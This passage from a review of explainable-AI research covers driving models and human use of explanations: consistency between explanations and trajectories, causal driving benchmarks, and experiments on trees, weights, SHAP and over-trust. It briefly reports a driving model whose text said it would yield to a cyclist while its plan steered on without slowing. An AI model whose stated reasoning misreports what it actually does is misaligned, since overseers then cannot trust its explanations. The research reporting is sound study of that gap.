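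Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to improve the match through training. They built Pinocchio, a model that checks whether the description fits the scene, whether each step of the reasoning follows from the one before, and whether the trajectory fits the stated reason. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for accurate trajectories. On German roads, which were not in the training data, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its trajectories. The model trained with the checks had a trajectory error about 4% higher.

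Google's Gemini model judged these results, and its judgments were also used to train Pinocchio, so the improvement may partly reflect Gemini's preferences. Foutter and colleagues also prove that, under their strict definition, consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could generate an explanation that matches its trajectory even if it chose that trajectory in a different way from the one the explanation describes.

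They also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its trajectory in only 4.6% of scenes (about three). The model trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% (five). In one scene, Alpamayo generated text saying that the car would yield to a cyclist, but it planned a trajectory that involved steering without slowing down.

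Giving correct answers about a scene doesn't guarantee appropriate driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects affected the car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. A question might be whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Most questions had only two possible answers. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The models also had to plan trajectories for the altered scenes. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical relationship with accuracy on the trajectories. Most models either overreacted to the change or kept to the path they had planned for the original scene.

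## Which explanations help people predict and correct the machine?

Small trees, tables and rules often help people predict what a machine will do, though many people would rather read a short sentence. But people who can predict a machine don't always notice when it is wrong. In some experiments, showing people exactly how a model worked made them worse at correcting it.

### Liking, trusting, predicting and correcting

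Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or how clear they find it. Trust is how much they rely on the machine, or say they would. Prediction is whether they can work out what the machine will do, and error detection is whether they notice when its output is wrong.

Suppose a car brakes for crossing stripes instead of pedestrians, and its display reads "braking for pedestrian" at every crossing. A passenger could like the display, trust the car and predict most of its stops, yet be unprepared for the car not to brake when someone steps into the road where there are no stripes. A truthful display would probably reduce the passenger's misplaced trust.

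Researchers usually test prediction by asking people what the model will output for a new input. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with 20 decisions in a task where general knowledge and visual intuition don't help, so anyone who scores above chance must have learned something about the model's rule. Driving experiments are harder to interpret because most people already know roughly when a car should brake.

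### Trees, tables and weights

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave inexperienced users the same kinds of problems to solve with decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules. People answered most accurately, fastest and most confidently with tables, and voted them the easiest to use. A table can therefore be easier to use than a tree that contains the same logic.

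In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) describe a newer experiment that compared decision trees with weighted sums, whose weights resemble the output of LIME and SHAP. They asked 340 people, recruited online, to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. Some participants saw a tree two or three levels deep that imitated the network, some saw a weighted sum that imitated it, and others saw a mixture. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory, then tried 40 times to reverse the network's output by changing one attribute.

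| Task | Data | Correct with tree | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict, from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the prediction tasks. The mushroom data were less linear, which suits a decision tree, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

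Trees were much harder to use from memory. When the tree was not on screen, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. People who had seen weights did about as well when the weights were hidden. In earlier think-aloud sessions, 24 students did similar tasks, and some remembered the wrong threshold or forgot which attribute came next. With weights, it was often enough to remember roughly which attributes pushed which way.

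The poor results for reversing an output may come partly from the explanations themselves. The tree and the weighted sum agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, but their boundaries between the two classes could differ from the network's. A participant could therefore move an input past the displayed threshold without changing the network's output. This would not happen if the tree were itself the policy, because the displayed thresholds would be the ones that determine the output.

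The experiment doesn't show whether trees are better than LIME or SHAP, because it used the same weights for every case, while LIME and SHAP calculate new numbers for each one. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe earlier comparisons with conflicting results. One study found that people predicted some models' behavior more precisely and with less effort using rules from Anchors, while a broader study found LIME more helpful than rules. They conclude that the better format depends on the task and the data.

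### When a clear model hides its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues separately tested people's ability to predict a model's output and to detect its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. Almost all the model's predicted prices were identical across groups, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

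In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its output. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. But they didn't follow it any more closely, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had simply adopted the model's predictions.

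Near the end of the experiment, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights, which showed where this mistake came from, corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

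The result was the same in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical US levels. It disappeared in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again made smaller corrections. With the warning, the groups did not differ significantly, and people corrected the model more overall.

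Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgment first and hiding a model's details until users request them. An engineer reviewing a car's recordings could decide what the car should have done before looking at the explanation. A safety driver has no time to write down a judgment, but a warning that the scene is unusual might still help. The experiments tested a weighted sum on members of the public, so results could differ for trees or trained drivers.

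### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Technical training doesn't prevent over-trust. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked data scientists to examine a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP and others used a generalized additive model (GAM), an intrinsically interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Eleven people explored the data and the model with one of the two tools, and only four of them questioned the jump. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user noticed the effect of being 38, could not explain it and decided it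 made sense, so over-trust was not limited to SHAP.

In a later, larger survey of 197 data scientists, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. The researchers had rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially with the GAM, but few expressed suspicion. The false charts made no significant difference to whether people thought the model was ready for use, and about two thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

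Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores in a local explanation represented, and more than half did not understand them at all. This is a serious problem for SHAP, whose values depend on background data that a chart doesn't show. The comparison does not isolate SHAP's effect, though, because the SHAP users examined a different model, an ensemble of trees with about the same accuracy.

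People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*, and likewise describe the experts as cautious and efficient and the novices as curious. Experts in other fields also find SHAP charts difficult. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under EU data protection law, one participant said SHAP helped with understanding the model, while two thought it could mislead.

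### Reading a tree while working with a robot

People who work with a robot may have to read its explanations while doing something else. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this in the video game Minecraft, where a person and a robot gather materials and the person builds a house. The robot chose its actions with a decision tree with only four leaves. One display showed the whole tree with the current path highlighted, and another showed just a short phrase with the result.

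In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both displays helped people understand the robot's current decision, but only the tree made them significantly better than people with no explanation at predicting what the robot would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves, and the benefit of the tree disappeared. Seventeen were classed as experts and 13 as novices, based on how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed the robot's guess about what the player was doing in addition to the robot's own decision.

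The two experiments are consistent, because spectators could give the tree their full attention and players could not. Experts may have lost more time because they already knew fairly well what a helpful robot would do. But the groups were small, and the researchers chose the cutoff for expertise after seeing the building times, so the effect of expertise needs a larger test.

Experts and novices both rated the same robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it had the tree than when it had no explanation, even though the tree had not made either group faster. A manufacturer that relied on these ratings would have chosen the tree display for everyone.

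### Preference and performance with driving agents

Matthew Gombolay's research group, which ran the Minecraft experiments, has also compared explanation formats for self-driving cars. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), people rated text as more usable than a decision tree, but the tree helped them predict the car's actions better. The group had found a similar result in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021). Participants preferred text, but those who saw a tree correctly predicted about one more of an agent's actions than those who saw text. Among people with little computing experience, however, one version of the text led to better predictions than the tree.

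Expertise therefore seems to have opposite effects in the group's experiments, perhaps partly because computing experience helps people read a tree, while Minecraft experience makes them need it less. A skilled driver without technical training could gain little from a tree, since they may find it hard to read and already know most of what it would explain.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Thirty participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the car's software suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or an image with the relevant regions highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these mentioned an irrelevant feature, such as the weather,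 which participants had learned beforehand to look for.

People liked explanations written as sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted images. Trees took the longest to read, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong. People who preferred a particular format did not do noticeably better with it.

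In a second experiment with 60 people, the software chose the format for each explanation. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when it considered only which formats each person liked than when it also considered which formats had led that person to make mistakes.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and planted the clues, which limits what these results show about error detection. When a real planner makes a mistake, its heat map or sentence may look normal, with no suspicious word as a clue, and the person then has to compare the explanation with the road.

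Other experiments compare the content of explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had 286 people work with six kinds of explanation or none, and found benefits from counterfactual ("what if") explanations. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people rated counterfactual explanations of driving below those that gave a purpose, such as "it changed lanes to reach its exit". Its two studies had 54 and 382 participants. The results are compatible because the earlier experiment did not include explanations that gave a purpose, and the later research asked people to judge the quality of explanations, not to work with a machine.

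Two Oxford papers report on 101 people who received several types of driving explanation, such as why the car stopped, why it did not keep going and what it would do if the light were green. *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues) proposes a tree-based method for producing them. *Why Not Explain?* (Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues) found a benefit from explanations that state a cause, but it studied people's perceptions, using factors that influence trust. An explanation can improve those perceptions without helping anyone notice that the car has interpreted the road incorrectly.

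### Time and attention at the wheel

Most of these participants were not much like the people who will use the explanations. The players in the Minecraft experiment were 20 years old on average, and Silva and colleagues mostly tested university students. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, almost half of those who took it. Their results therefore describe people who understood the display, but a robotaxi company can't select its passengers by comprehension.

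The models were also tiny. The trees in *Rules or Weights?* had at most three levels and the Minecraft trees had two, while many trees that control simulated robots are far too large to read. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between their simpler and more complex explanations, but comparing two levels with three is weak evidence about a tree with hundreds of leaves.

Time is probably the biggest difference between these studies and real driving. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how their participants reasoned. It roughly estimated that one wine prediction would take 9.1 seconds by following the tree and 11.1 seconds by judging the weights by eye. A car at 50 km/h travels about 126 metres in the first case and 154 metres in the second. In the driving simulation by Silva and colleagues, people chose only the route and never had to take over the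 steering or brakes. The CW-Net tests put a safety driver in a real car, but only on a closed course.

A safety driver who has to react within a second or two can't read a tree, so most of the tree's value would have to come from studying it before the drive. The wine and mushroom experiment had a similar from-memory condition, in which people who had seen a tree predicted correctly only 63.9% of the time. But their whole session lasted about 51 minutes. A driver who worked with the same small tree for weeks might remember it much better, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.
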